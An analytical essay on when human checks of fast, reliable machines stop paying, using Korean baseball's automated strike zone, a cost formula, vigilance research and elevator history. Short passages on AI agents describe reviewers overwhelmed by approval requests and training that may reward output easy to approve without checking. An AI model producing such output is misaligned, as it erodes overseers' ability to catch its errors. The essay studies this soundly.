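# Human checks on fast, reliable machines: why they become inefficient and why they persist

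## What a human check is and what it costs

A human check is a point in an automatic process at which a person approves, watches or repeats what a machine has done. Organisations usually add these checks while a machine is new and its mistakes are common, and some keep them for decades after the mistakes have become rare. Whether a check is still worth having depends on how often the machine errs, how many of those errors the person catches, how many good results the person spoils, and how much money and time the checking takes. Professional baseball in South Korea is a small example where nearly all of this is public.

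The plate umpire in baseball crouches behind the catcher and rules on each pitch the batter lets pass. A pitch is a strike if it crosses the strike zone, a box of air above home plate whose height depends on the batter's, and a ball otherwise. Three strikes end the batter's turn, and four balls send him to first base. Since the start of the 2024 season, a computer has made these rulings in the top Korean league. Cameras track the pitch, the computer works out whether it touched the zone, and a voice in the umpire's earpiece gives him the answer, which he announces. The Korea Baseball Organization (KBO), which runs the league, had worked on this automated ball-strike system (ABS) in its minor league since 2020. According to The Korea Times' *KBO to adopt robot umpire, pitch clock in 2024* (2023), the KBO adopted the system to make calls precise, consistent and fair to both pitchers and hitters.

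The early versions were poor. 羅, in *ABS貴又難伺候 韓職陣痛期逾4年*, describes minor-league trials in which turning a result into speech and sending it to the earpiece took 1.5 to 2 seconds, broadcast equipment interfered with the signal, and pitches that had already bounced in the dirt came back as strikes. 정 (2026), in *비와 미세먼지, 악천후 판독불가 올해는 없다..2년 차 ABS 대폭 업그레이드*, gives the supplier's later figures: in 2025 the cameras tracked 99.97% of pitches and a call took about 0.2 seconds. That leaves about one pitch in 3,300 without a reading, typically in rain or heavy dust. (The figure counts the pitches that the cameras managed to follow, which is not the same as the pitches they placed correctly.)

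Human umpires had not set a high standard. *Analyzing the Impact of the Automatic Ball-Strike System in Professional Baseball* (2024), a study of 2,515 Korean league games, found the machine's strike zone more consistent than the umpires', and cites a count of about 14 wrong calls a game in Major League Baseball in 2018. Some of the umpires' errors also seem to have favored star hitters. Popular Science reported on a University of Michigan study in which famous hitters walked less and struck out more in 2024 than the year before. The researchers took this as a sign that umpires had been giving stars the benefit of the doubt.

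*Automatic ball judgment and defensive shift restrictions*, an unsigned repost of the league's guidance for 2024, says that the machine's call is final, that nobody may protest it, and that the umpire judges pitches himself only when the system breaks down. He therefore has a **vestigial role** in calling balls and strikes, meaning a human role that remains after a machine has taken over the task the role was created for, and in which the person changes almost no outcomes.

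*Robot ump, human error and a hot mic* (Bulley, 2024) reconstructs a game in Daegu on 14 April 2024 in which the system registered a strike and the plate umpire, Moon Seong-hoon, called a ball. The dugouts then received the machine's calls on tablets, 20 seconds to a minute late, and by the time the visiting manager came out to object, his pitcher had thrown three more pitches. The rules allowed an appeal only before the next pitch, so the wrong call stood. A broadcast microphone then picked up the crew chief, Lee Min-ho, coaching Moon to claim that he had heard "ball". Nobody outside the crew knows whether Moon misheard, lost concentration or forgot to wait for the system's voice. In any case, he made a **wrong override**, replacing a correct machine decision with an incorrect one.

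The league responded by adding more people and more earpieces. The Korea Times' *KBO gives clubs in-ear devices to track automated calls in real time* (2024) reports that all ten clubs got devices that relay the call at the same time as the umpire's, and that the KBO let the ABS official at each game step in when the umpire announces something different. Several people now check that the umpire repeats the machine's call correctly. The league could presumably have sent the call straight to the scoreboard, but it chose to have the umpire keep announcing it.

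The umpire still has many other duties, including ruling on plays at home plate. 스포츠월드's *비디오 판독 제도 개선 나선 프로야구, 투수 이물질 검사도 강화* (2026) describes one that has recently grown. Since 2026, umpires have searched every starting pitcher for foreign substances at least twice a game and every relief pitcher at least once. Because the umpire has to be on the field anyway, having him relay the call adds almost nothing to the league's wage bill. Most people in comparable positions elsewhere have no other duties to justify their salaries.

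### Kinds of human check

A **human in the loop** must approve or act before the system's decision takes effect. A **human on the loop** watches a system that acts by itself, and can step in. The Korean plate umpire is in the loop because a pitch has no official result until he announces one. The ABS official is on the loop, although he mainly watches the umpire.

Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, adopt a taxonomy in which the person in the loop is part of the process that produces the output, while the person on the loop stands outside that process and can correct it. They conclude that only the person on the loop provides proper oversight, and that someone who routinely approves every output provides none. This seems too strong as a general verdict on approvals, because a person who reads each case and occasionally refuses one is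 overseeing something. But they are right that a required approval guarantees very little. It ensures that the process stops when the person is absent, but a person who is present can still approve an output without looking at it.

A **nominal check** is a required human review in which the reviewer has too little time, information or authority to change the result. For example, an official may have to sign several hundred computer-drafted decisions a day without being able to open the files behind them. The signature looks the same whether the drafts are excellent or dreadful. A check can be nominal whether or not the machine is reliable, whereas in a vestigial role the machine does the task well and leaves the person little to correct. The Korean umpire also lacks authority, but nobody presents his announcement as a review of the machine, so nobody relies on it as one. People do rely on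 nominal checks, so a nominal check on a bad machine is more dangerous than a vestigial role.

If reviewers change one decision in 10,000, the machine may be very accurate, or the reviewers may be approving its decisions without checking them. The count of changed decisions is equally consistent with both explanations. Telling them apart requires a separate estimate of the **machine error rate**, the share of cases in which the automatic system is wrong before any human looks.

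American major league baseball has a check that plainly still works, though there the machine checks the person. Since the 2026 season, the umpire calls the pitch by eye, and the batter, pitcher or catcher may ask the tracking system to review the call. Under the rules given in Baseball Savant's *ABS Dashboard*, each team starts with two challenges and loses the right to challenge after two failures. In *김혜성이 띄운 ‘ABS’… 기싸움 줄이고 심판은 ‘눈칫밥’*, 류 (2026) counted 971 challenges by 14 April, of which 54% changed the call, each within about 15 seconds. In one spring-training game, described in 스포츠조선's *이것이 ABS입니다…ML 시범경기서 5번이나 판정 번복 진땀 뺀 심판, 사연은* (2026), the plate umpire had to reverse himself five times in three innings. The 54% is not the umpires' error rate, because players contest only the calls they believe to be wrong and have few challenges to waste.

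The American rule also requires little work, because most pitches never go to review. Two other arrangements limit how much people have to check. In **exception review**, people see only the cases that the system or a fixed rule flags as unusual. In a **sampling audit**, people check a random share of decisions afterwards to measure the error rate, so the decisions aren't delayed. Exception review aims to correct individual cases. An audit is mainly a way to learn about the machine, though it may also correct some of the cases it samples.

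People who review cases afterwards may not know whether their work changes anything. In a three-month study by Faas and colleagues, eight university tutors read conversation logs from an AI learning assistant used by 159 students and gave feedback on at least five conversations a week. The tutors remained unsure whether their feedback made any difference, even after the researchers redesigned the interface to address such complaints. Their doubt was reasonable, since they were a small group and the lecturer fed their comments into the assistant only once.

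### The value of one check

To put a number on a check, one compares what happens with it and without it. For a single case, the value of the check is

V = e·d·L − (1 − e)·f·M − c − w·t

The first term is the average harm the check prevents, where *e* is the machine's error rate, *d* is the **detection rate** (the share of the machine's errors that the checker catches), and *L* is the harm from an uncaught error. The second term is the harm the check causes, where *f* is the rate at which the checker overrides correct decisions and *M* is the harm from one such override. The checker's cost per case is *c*, the delay is *t*, and the cost per unit of delay is *w*. The check is worth having when V is above zero.

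As an illustration with round numbers, suppose a reviewer catches 70% of a machine's errors, spoils one correct decision in a thousand and costs $5 a case. Suppose also that a mistake of either kind does $10,000 of harm and that delay costs nothing. If the machine handles a million cases a year and is wrong 1% of the time, it makes 10,000 errors. The reviewer catches 7,000 of them, which saves $70 million, but also spoils 990 correct decisions, which costs $9.9 million. After the $5 million cost of employing the reviewer, the check gains about $55 million, or $55 a case.

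Then the machine improves a hundredfold, to one error in 10,000, and the reviewer works as before. In a year the machine makes 100 errors and the reviewer catches 70 of them. The reviewer also makes about 1,000 correct decisions wrong, because nearly a million of the decisions under review are still correct. The check now adds about 14 errors for every one it removes, and it loses about $14 a case.

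Somewhere between those two machines the check stops paying. Setting V to zero gives the break-even error rate:

e = (f·M + c + w·t) / (d·L + f·M)

With the numbers above, the break-even error rate is 15/7,010, or about one error in 470. If the detection rate falls to 0.3, the check stops being worthwhile once errors are rarer than about one in 200.

| Machine error rate | Value per case, d = 0.7 | Value per case, d = 0.3 |
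|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | +$55 | +$15 |
| 1 in 200 | +$20 | about $0 |
| 1 in 500 | −$1 | −$9 |
| 1 in 1,000 | −$8 | −$12 |
| 1 in 10,000 | −$14 | −$15 |

The two columns differ widely in the upper rows but hardly at all at the bottom, where almost no errors are left to detect. A fixed detection rate is a generous assumption, since people tend to catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare. If that happens here, the results of a real check would move from the first column towards the second as the machine improves, and the check would become unprofitable sooner than the first column suggests.

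The check costs about $15 per case, of which $10 comes from wrong overrides and only $5 from the reviewer's pay. Even an unpaid reviewer would do more harm than good once the machine made fewer than about one error in 700 cases. The Korean umpire is close to this case, because relaying the machine's calls costs almost nothing. But the rules don't let him overrule the machine, so his detection rate is zero. Except in the rare breakdowns when he takes over, he can affect a correct call only by announcing it wrongly, as Moon did.

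The same arithmetic shows why exception review can remain worthwhile when checking every case is not. Suppose the machine errs once in 1,000 cases, so that checking everything loses $8 a case. Suppose also that a rule flags the oddest 2% of cases, and that these contain 60% of the errors. The error rate among flagged cases is then 3%, and each check gains about $195. Spread over all cases, that is a gain of nearly $4 a case, compared with a loss of $8 from checking everything. The gain depends on how well the rule picks out errors. If it did no better than chance, reviewers would still lose $8 on each case they checked, though they would check fewer cases.

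An audit costs much less than reviewing every case, at least for error rates near the break-even point. If auditors check *n* random cases and find no errors, they can be about 95% confident that the true error rate is below 3/*n*. About 1,400 clean cases would suggest that the machine errs less than once in 470 cases, provided the auditors catch every error. If they catch only 70% of errors, they need about 2,000 clean cases. At $5 a case, that comes to $10,000, compared with $5 million for reviewing all of the year's million cases. Showing that a machine errs less than once in 10,000 cases takes at least 30,000 clean cases, so auditing a very reliable machine is a large undertaking.

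### What speed does to a check

The worked example set the cost of delay at zero, which is often close enough for a slow machine. Faster machines change this in two ways, even when the reviewer's work stays the same.

If a reviewer can clear an average of 60 cases an hour, and cases arrive at random and vary in length, the delay depends on the reviewer's spare capacity, which is the number of cases they can clear in an hour minus the number that arrive. In the simplest standard queueing model, the average time a case spends waiting and under review is one hour divided by that spare capacity. At 54 arrivals an hour, the spare capacity is six and a case takes 10 minutes on average. At 59 arrivals, the spare capacity is one and a case takes an hour on average. At 60 or more, the queue grows without limit. If every review took exactly a minute, the delays would be about half as long but would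 climb in the same way.

Adding five cases an hour to a reviewer who already receives 54 would increase the delay sixfold, from 10 minutes to an hour. A manager might well think she could take them, because she is idle for six minutes in every hour and looks underused. If holding up a case costs $60 an hour, a 10-minute delay moves the break-even point in the earlier example from one error in 470 to one in 280, and an hour's delay moves it to about one in 93. At the higher volume, it may therefore be better to stop checking a machine whose error rate justified checks at the lower volume.

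A second reviewer sharing the same line would cut the average wait from an hour to under a minute and a half, but would require a second salary. The first reviewer could shorten the line without that expense by spending less time on each case. Her detection rate would then presumably drop, and the check would gradually become nominal without anyone having decided that it should. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) is a study for the Australian government of AI programs that act on their own and deal with one another. The failures it is concerned with include oversight that saturates faster than people can intervene.

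A faster machine also makes review a larger share of the time a job takes. Suppose a machine takes 10 hours to do a job and a person then takes an hour to review the result, for a total of 11 hours. If a new machine does the same work in 6 minutes and the review still takes an hour, the job takes 66 minutes. The machine is a hundred times faster, but the whole job is only ten times faster. Even if the machine took no time at all, the hour of review would limit the gain to elevenfold. Engineers know this limit as Amdahl's law, which comes from a similar limit on computers when part of the work can't be sped up.

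The review took up 9% of the time in the old arrangement, when probably nobody thought of it as a delay, and it takes up 91% in the new one. Hiring more reviewers helps less here than it does with a queue. More jobs can be reviewed at once, but each job still takes an hour to review unless the reviewers can divide it between them.

### What the formula leaves out

*L* is an average, so it can obscure rare disasters. Suppose that one machine error in a thousand costs $100 million and the others cost $10,000 as before. The average harm per error rises from $10,000 to about $110,000. For a machine that errs once in 1,000 cases, the check now gains $62 a case instead of losing $8, assuming that the reviewer catches the disastrous errors as often as the ordinary ones. Such a disaster would occur about once in a million cases, so an organisation could run for years without recording one and would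 feel justified in using the $10,000 figure. Where a single error could kill many people or bankrupt the firm, even a correct average is a weak guide to how much risk is acceptable.

The formula also treats each case as independent, but a machine's errors often come in batches with one cause. Korean baseball players suspect their league's automated strike zone of such errors. When 김 (2026) surveyed the league for *경기마다, 심지어 이닝마다 달라진다" 구단들은 왜, ABS를 '전력 분석' 하고 있나*, 39 of 40 players said that the zone differs between stadiums, and all ten clubs admitted to studying the differences. In *If the players hadn't been pushed this far*, Kim (2026) reports a club official's claim that in some stadiums the coordinates move between series or even from day to day. The KBO concedes that no two parks can be perfectly alike, but denies that the differences can be large or that wind shifts the zone. Outsiders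 can't easily settle the dispute, because the players go largely by feel and, as 김 points out, nobody has shown that the clubs' instruments are more accurate than the league's.

If the players are right, a camera slightly out of place affects every borderline pitch of an evening. The umpire with the earpiece is unlikely to notice, because a shift of a few centimetres is invisible in any single call. The clubs noticed by comparing hundreds of calls with data from other tracking equipment, which is closer to an audit than to a check of each case. When errors share a cause, detecting the first one can be worth far more than *L*, because whoever finds it can fix the cause and prevent the rest. A reviewer who corrects only the case in front of her, without reporting the error, loses most of that value.

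A check can also work by deterring people. Umpires, for example, search pitchers for foreign substances and eject any pitcher they catch, who then misses ten games. If the searches find nothing all season, they have no benefit under the formula, yet pitchers may be leaving the substances at home because they expect a search. For the same reason, a low count of corrections is a poor measure of a reviewer's value when people have a motive to cheat the machine. But a person doesn't have to examine every case to deter cheating. Unpredictable random searches may work nearly as well.

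Finally, a person can be held responsible for a decision. After the Daegu game the KBO dismissed Lee and suspended Moon and a third umpire for three months without pay, which Asia Business Daily's *The Highest Level of Disciplinary Action in History* calls the strongest action the league had ever taken against an umpire. The league cannot discipline a camera. The first baseman Choi Ji-man, who returned to Korea after eight seasons in the American major league, told 길 (2026), in *이건 진짜 아니다, 국제 경쟁력 떨어져*, that he had asked an umpire how a certain pitch could be a strike, and that many umpires reply that they do not know either. He said he could understand a mistake by an umpire. The umpire who announces a camera's call often cannot explain it, and in other settings a person in that position can be blamed for results he could not affect.

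Players have begun to take their questions to the people who set the machine. In December 2026, after three seasons with the system, Park Hae-min, the new head of the players' association, told 길 (2026), in *선수협 박해민 신임 회장, 첫 과제는 ABS*, that the league planned to lower the top of the strike zone the following year. The players, he said, would discuss the change at spring camp and send the league their opinion. Kim found no players who wanted umpires to call the pitches again.

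## How well people catch the rare errors of a reliable machine

The worked example assumed that a reviewer catches 70% of a machine's errors whether it makes 10,000 a year or 100. Real reviewers probably can't keep up that rate when errors are rare. Since the Second World War, psychologists have studied how people watch for rare events, and they have mostly found that the rarer the events, the larger the share people miss.

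### Watching and searching for rare things

The research began with British airmen who searched for German submarines by watching radar screens on long flights over the Bay of Biscay. They were well trained and had good reason to try hard, but they missed more submarines the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. In his Clock Test, people watched a pointer step around a blank dial for two hours and reported the occasional double step. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a National Academies review of such experiments, reports that accuracy falls by about 10% in the first half hour and more slowly after that. It also reports that when a session contains fewer signals, people detect a smaller share of them and respond more slowly.

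Later experiments on visual search are closer to the work of someone who reviews files or images one at a time. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures made of overlapping, see-through photographs. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. They reported a tool that wasn't there about 0.03% of the time.

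In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs studied much rarer targets, using millions of searches from a game in which players inspect luggage for banned items. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Professional inspectors may do better than 27%, because players have less at stake and may hardly know what the rarest items look like.

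Professionals miss rare targets too. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, found the same effect in people who had just learned to screen bags. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes a study in which researchers slipped 50 cancers and 50 normal cases into a hospital's ordinary breast screening over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six radiologists missed fewer of the cancers when they read the same 100 cases in a test session, where half the cases showed cancer.

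*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets became rare, people's ability to tell them from harmless objects hardly changed, but people demanded much more evidence before saying they had found one.

This caution can be sensible. In the standard model of such decisions, each picture gives the observer an impression, and she reports a target when the impression is stronger than some threshold. Suppose that targets give stronger impressions than other pictures by three standard deviations on average. An observer trying to make as few mistakes as possible would then miss 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one, 22% when one in ten did, 51% when one in a hundred did and 79% when one in a thousand did. Wolfe's observers missed a smaller share of the rare targets than this model predicts.

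A reviewer who almost never objects may therefore be responding reasonably to how rarely the machine is wrong. Her reluctance to object becomes a mistake when a missed error does far more harm than a false alarm. If a missed error does 99 times the harm and the machine is wrong in one case in a hundred, she should use the same threshold for objecting as she would if it were wrong half the time and both mistakes were equally harmful. An employer who reprimands her equally for missed errors and false alarms encourages her to miss errors.

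Caution may not fully explain the misses. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tracked the attention of 60 people as they searched and attributed most of the misses to mind wandering. There is also little evidence at the error rates that matter most for a reliable machine. Most of the experiments that Caruso and colleagues pooled put targets in 2% to 5% of the displays, and very few went below 1%. The smaller studies reported larger shifts, which suggests the published record exaggerates the effect.

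### Watching a machine

The people in these experiments searched for targets themselves. Someone supervising a machine has another reason to relax, because the machine is already searching.

In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) had 24 adults use a simple flight simulation. The participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while a computer monitored four gauges and corrected malfunctions. Each ten-minute block had 16 malfunctions. The computer caught 14 per block for some participants, nine for others, and alternately 14 and nine for the rest. The experimenters told everyone that the computer would miss some malfunctions and that they had to catch those themselves.

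After four blocks, the people with the alternating computer were catching more than 80% of the malfunctions it missed. Those with a constant computer caught far fewer, and it made no significant difference whether their computer missed two malfunctions per block or seven. They seem to have stopped looking because the computer's performance stayed the same, even when it was bad. In the last 20 minutes, the experimenters switched off the automatic correction. The people who had worked with a constant computer improved but never caught up with the others.

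Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported that the gap appeared after about 20 minutes, and that it disappeared when watching the gauges was a person's only task. This suggests that people withdraw attention from the machine because they need it elsewhere. If so, a supervisor with several other duties would catch fewer errors than one with none, but would also cost less. Even the better computer in these experiments failed about every five minutes, so they provide little direct evidence about a machine that fails once a year.

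Psychologists call the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong **automation bias**. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) that it affects experts as well as novices, and teams as well as individuals, and that neither training nor instructions prevent it. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* mentions an experiment at Volvo in which almost 30% of people let a semi-autonomous car drive into an object on the road.

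### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why this problem is hard to design away in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She was writing mainly about chemical plants and similar processes, where engineers had automated normal operation and left an operator to watch the controls and take over if something went wrong.

In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge cited Mackworth to argue that nobody can maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An automatic alarm therefore has to do the monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Managers often tried to keep operators alert by making them log the readings, but she noted that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

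Even an attentive operator may be unable to judge the machine's decisions. If a plant uses a computer because it can weigh more factors than a person, and do so faster, the operator can't check its decisions as it makes them. She can only judge whether they look acceptable, yet the plant installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough. Bainbridge called this an impossible task. One solution is to make the computer use methods and a speed that a person can follow, but this gives up some of its advantage.

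Automation also takes away the practice that people need for taking over. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with a few adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots and makes it swing around the target. After years of watching, an experienced operator may have lost this skill, yet will have to take over when the plant is behaving strangely. The operator also lacks a current picture of the process. Manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to see how the plant was behaving, but an emergency leaves no time for that. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, whom later generations could not replace. She concluded that the most successful automatic systems may need the largest investment in training people.

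Her claim about attention is too strong. Mackworth's watchers got worse by only about a tenth in the first half hour, and *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes several experiments with complicated displays in which people hardly declined over several hours, although they missed plenty of signals throughout. The argument about lost practice doesn't depend on that claim, because even a perfectly attentive operator may see at once that something is wrong and no longer know what to do about it.

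### Whether a person improves on the machine

Checking can also make a good machine's results worse. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) collected 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. In nearly all of them, a person saw the system's output and made the final decision. On average, the combination did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23.

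The average combines gains and losses. When people were better than the system, adding its advice improved performance by 0.46 standard deviations over people alone. When the system was better, adding a person reduced performance by 0.54 standard deviations compared with the system alone. An experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, discussed in the meta-analysis, found both results with the same design. In classifying birds, people scored 81%, the system 73% and the combination 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the system 73% and the combination 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task, unlike those who are bad at it, also know when to distrust the machine.

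The AI systems in these experiments are old, and a system that is wrong about a quarter of the time is far from reliable. The division probably matters more today than the average. As systems overtake people at more tasks, more human checks will fall into the group where the person made things worse. An organisation may still want the check if the person knows something the machine doesn't, or if some errors are much worse than others, which average accuracy doesn't show.

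Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the same experiments and think the result is too pessimistic. The typical participant judged about 30 cases in a single session, without practice and without finding out which answers were right. In the few studies that did give this feedback, people working with the system tended to do slightly better than the better of the two alone, though the estimate is uncertain. Studies with and without feedback differed most clearly when the system also explained its answers, with a gain of about 0.3 standard deviations when people got feedback and a loss of about the same size when they didn't. No study had varied feedback deliberately, so something else about those studies may explain the difference.

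Feedback may do less for the reviewer of a very reliable machine. If the machine errs once in 1,000 cases, most runs of 30 cases contain no errors, and she mainly learns from the feedback that the machine was right. In the search experiments that Caruso and colleagues pooled, people who were told the right answer after every trial became more reluctant to report rare targets than people who were never told. Feedback can help a reviewer learn what a machine's errors look like, but she needs to see a fair number of them.

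Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, reports that people in his experiments relied more and more on systems that gave them direct answers. When those systems later gave wrong guidance, people who had come to rely on them were worse at spotting even obvious errors.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) extends Bainbridge's argument to people who supervise AI agents, programs that carry out many steps on their own. An agent produces plans, tool calls and explanations faster than a person can read them, and asks for approval so often that people stop paying attention to what they approve. Mitchell and colleagues add that developers who train later systems on these approvals may end up rewarding agents for output that is easy to approve without checking, a danger that Bainbridge's plants did not have.

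They also argue that supervising agents weakens the skills people need to supervise them. They cite studies reporting weaker critical thinking and lost skill among people who use AI for long periods, but some of this evidence is preliminary. One study, for example, found reduced brain connectivity in people writing essays with a language model, which doesn't establish that they became worse writers. The argument seems plausible to the extent that people now skip work they used to practise. It is still unclear how quickly they lose the skill and how much of it they lose.

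### Ways to keep reviewers attentive

There is better evidence for planting test errors among the real cases than for most other remedies. In the first experiment in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls, with a T in one display out of ten. Adding 50 test displays to 250 ordinary ones, and showing people the answer after each test display, raised the share of Ts they found in the ordinary displays, while false alarms remained rare. In further experiments, the benefit came from people's impression that targets were more common, and it mostly applied to targets resembling the planted ones.

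Many countries require airports to do something similar. Software projects a fictitious gun or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag, and when the screener spots it, she learns immediately that it was a test. Airports use the results mainly for training and for monitoring each screener. Planted errors also measure the detection rate directly, which helps determine whether a reviewer who hardly ever changes a decision is still looking.

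For a machine that errs once in 1,000 cases, planting about nine errors per 1,000 real cases would raise the rate that the reviewer sees to 1%, and planting 110 would raise it to 10%. Planting nine adds less than 1% to the reviewer's work. Choosing which errors to plant is harder, because whoever runs the machine will already have fixed many of its familiar errors, and the next serious one may not resemble any of them. Bainbridge also warned that artificially increasing a computer's failures would make operators distrust it. Telling people immediately which errors were planted, as the airports do, should reduce that distrust.

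Several simpler ideas have failed. According to Becker and colleagues, people still missed rare targets when they had to wait before answering, or when an eye tracker showed them which parts of the picture they hadn't looked at. Having a second person search as well helped in one study but not in another. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that motivation and misleading feedback about performance both help, though an employer could hardly mislead its reviewers for long before they found out.

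Mitchell and colleagues propose rotating people between tasks, or between doing a task with AI and doing it unaided, but they don't test this. The early drop in Mackworth's experiments suggests that short shifts may help anyone who watches a screen. Rotation would do less to change a reviewer's well-founded belief that the next case is probably fine, because she would still hold it at the start of each new shift.

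They also propose that reviewers record their own judgement before seeing the machine's. This keeps the machine from influencing them, but it means doing the whole job again, and someone still has to decide what to do when the two disagree. Suppose the machine is wrong in one case out of 1,000, the reviewer is wrong in one out of 20, their errors are unrelated, and each case needs a yes or a no. In 100,000 cases they will disagree about 5,090 times, and the machine will be right in 4,995 of those. A reviewer who always trusted her own judgement would overturn about 53 correct decisions for every error she fixed. If each disagreement only triggered a closer look, reviewers would re-examine about 5% of the cases, and those would include 95% of the machine's errors.

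The evidence is mixed on the order in which people and machines should work. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites a meta-analysis of 52 health-care studies in which clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when either handed the case to the other.

Showing people only the cases the machine is unsure about, a form of exception review, should also keep them more alert, because errors are more common among those cases. In the earlier example, 3% of the flagged cases were wrong, and people in search experiments still find most targets at that rate. Few experiments have tested this directly. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three that divided the work between person and machine in advance, and the average gain of 0.22 standard deviations could easily be due to chance. They also found that just showing people the machine's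 confidence made no reliable difference. Exception review uses that confidence to choose which cases people see, which may work better, but it misses every error the machine makes with high confidence.

None of these measures preserves the skill of doing the job by hand. Bainbridge suggested that operators run the process themselves for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that idea seemed absurd. Airlines encourage pilots to fly by hand from time to time for the same reason. Simulators, like planted errors, can only cover faults that someone has thought of. Bainbridge therefore wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies instead of responses to particular faults.

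### The break-even point when detection falls

The detection rate *d* therefore tends to fall with the machine error rate *e*. As a rough illustration, suppose that *d* is 70% when the machine errs once in 100 cases, as in Wolfe's experiment, and 27% when it errs once in 1,000, as with the rarest items in the luggage game. Between these two points, suppose that *d* falls by the same amount each time *e* halves. The other figures come from the earlier example.

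| Machine error rate | Detection rate | Value per case | Value if detection stayed at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 70% | +$55 | +$55 |
| 1 in 200 | 57% | +$14 | +$20 |
| 1 in 500 | 40% | −$7 | −$1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 27% | −$12 | −$8 |

The check now breaks even at about one error in 320 cases, compared with one in 470 when the detection rate was constant. The two sets of experiments differ in too many ways for the exact figure to mean much, but it is fairly safe to say that the break-even error rate rises.

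Reviewers who demand more evidence before objecting also make fewer wrong overrides, which works in the check's favor. If they overrode 0.03% of correct decisions, the false-alarm rate in Wolfe's experiment, instead of 0.1%, the break-even point would be about one error in 500 decisions. If they also caught a constant 70% of errors, it would be about one in 875.

As a machine improves, its reviewer catches a smaller share of its errors, but the two together do not become more dangerous. If the machine handles a million cases a year and gets one in 100 wrong, a reviewer who catches 70% of the errors misses 3,000. If the machine improves to one error in 10,000 and she catches only 27%, she misses 73.

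## Elevator operators

Elevator operators originally drove the elevators. Over about sixty years, engineers automated their tasks one by one, and the job then disappeared from nearly all buildings.

On an early elevator, the operator used a lever or a rope to control the car's direction and speed. He had to slow down before the landing and stop level with it, because passengers could trip on a step of even a few centimetres. He opened and closed two sets of doors, one on the car and one on the shaft. He also chose where to stop, based on the floors passengers asked for and a panel that showed which landings had people waiting. He was fully in the loop, since the car moved only when he operated it.

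Large buildings also employed a starter, who stood in the lobby and told each operator when to leave. The cars in a bank, typically four to eight, left in rotation at regular intervals. Without coordination, elevators bunch up because the first car stops for everyone who is waiting and falls behind, while the next finds empty landings and catches up. If six cars each take 150 seconds for a round trip, a person who arrives at random waits an average of 12.5 seconds when the cars are evenly spaced, 25 seconds apart, and 75 seconds when all six travel together.

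### The devices that replaced them

| Task | Device | First used |
|---|---|---|
| Driving to a chosen floor | Push buttons | 1890s, in houses |
| Stopping level at high speed | Automatic levelling | Early 1920s |
| Choosing the order of stops | Signal and collective control | Mid-1920s |
| Closing the doors safely | Automatic doors | 1948 |
| Spacing the cars | Group dispatching | 1950 |

Elevator World's *The History of Operatorless Elevators*, a series by the architectural historian Lee Gray, traces the push button to patents of the 1880s. The first push-button elevators went into private houses and small apartment buildings. Passengers called the car, pressed the button for their floor, and opened and closed the doors themselves when getting in and out. The car answered one call at a time and stopped accurately only at low speed. That was good enough for a house, but in an office tower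 a thousand people might arrive in a half-hour rush. If each call took a minute, six such cars would answer only 180 calls in that time.

Automatic levelling solved the accuracy problem by switching the car to a second, slower motor as it neared the landing. In 1925 three engineers at Otis, the elevator manufacturer, applied for patents on a system that stored calls and had the car pick up everyone going the same way. When several cars were running, only one answered each call.

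The engineers designed versions with and without an operator. In the version with an operator, according to Elevator World, he pressed the buttons for the floors that passengers named, closed the doors and started the car. The machine controlled where the car stopped. A panel showed him which landings had calls, which Gray considers redundant because the car would stop there anyway. But the operator could skip landings when the car was full, reverse it mid-trip or cut the power in an emergency.

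In the version without an operator, passengers still worked the doors by hand. Power doors were already on sale. In cars with operators, they opened by themselves, but the operator closed them with a lever. Gray suspects that the power doors of the time were too crude to use without an operator. A door that closes at the wrong moment can hit somebody, which is much worse than opening a little late.

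Busy buildings therefore kept their operators. Some used a compromise called dual control, in which operators drove the cars during the morning, noon and evening rushes and passengers used the buttons for the rest of the day.

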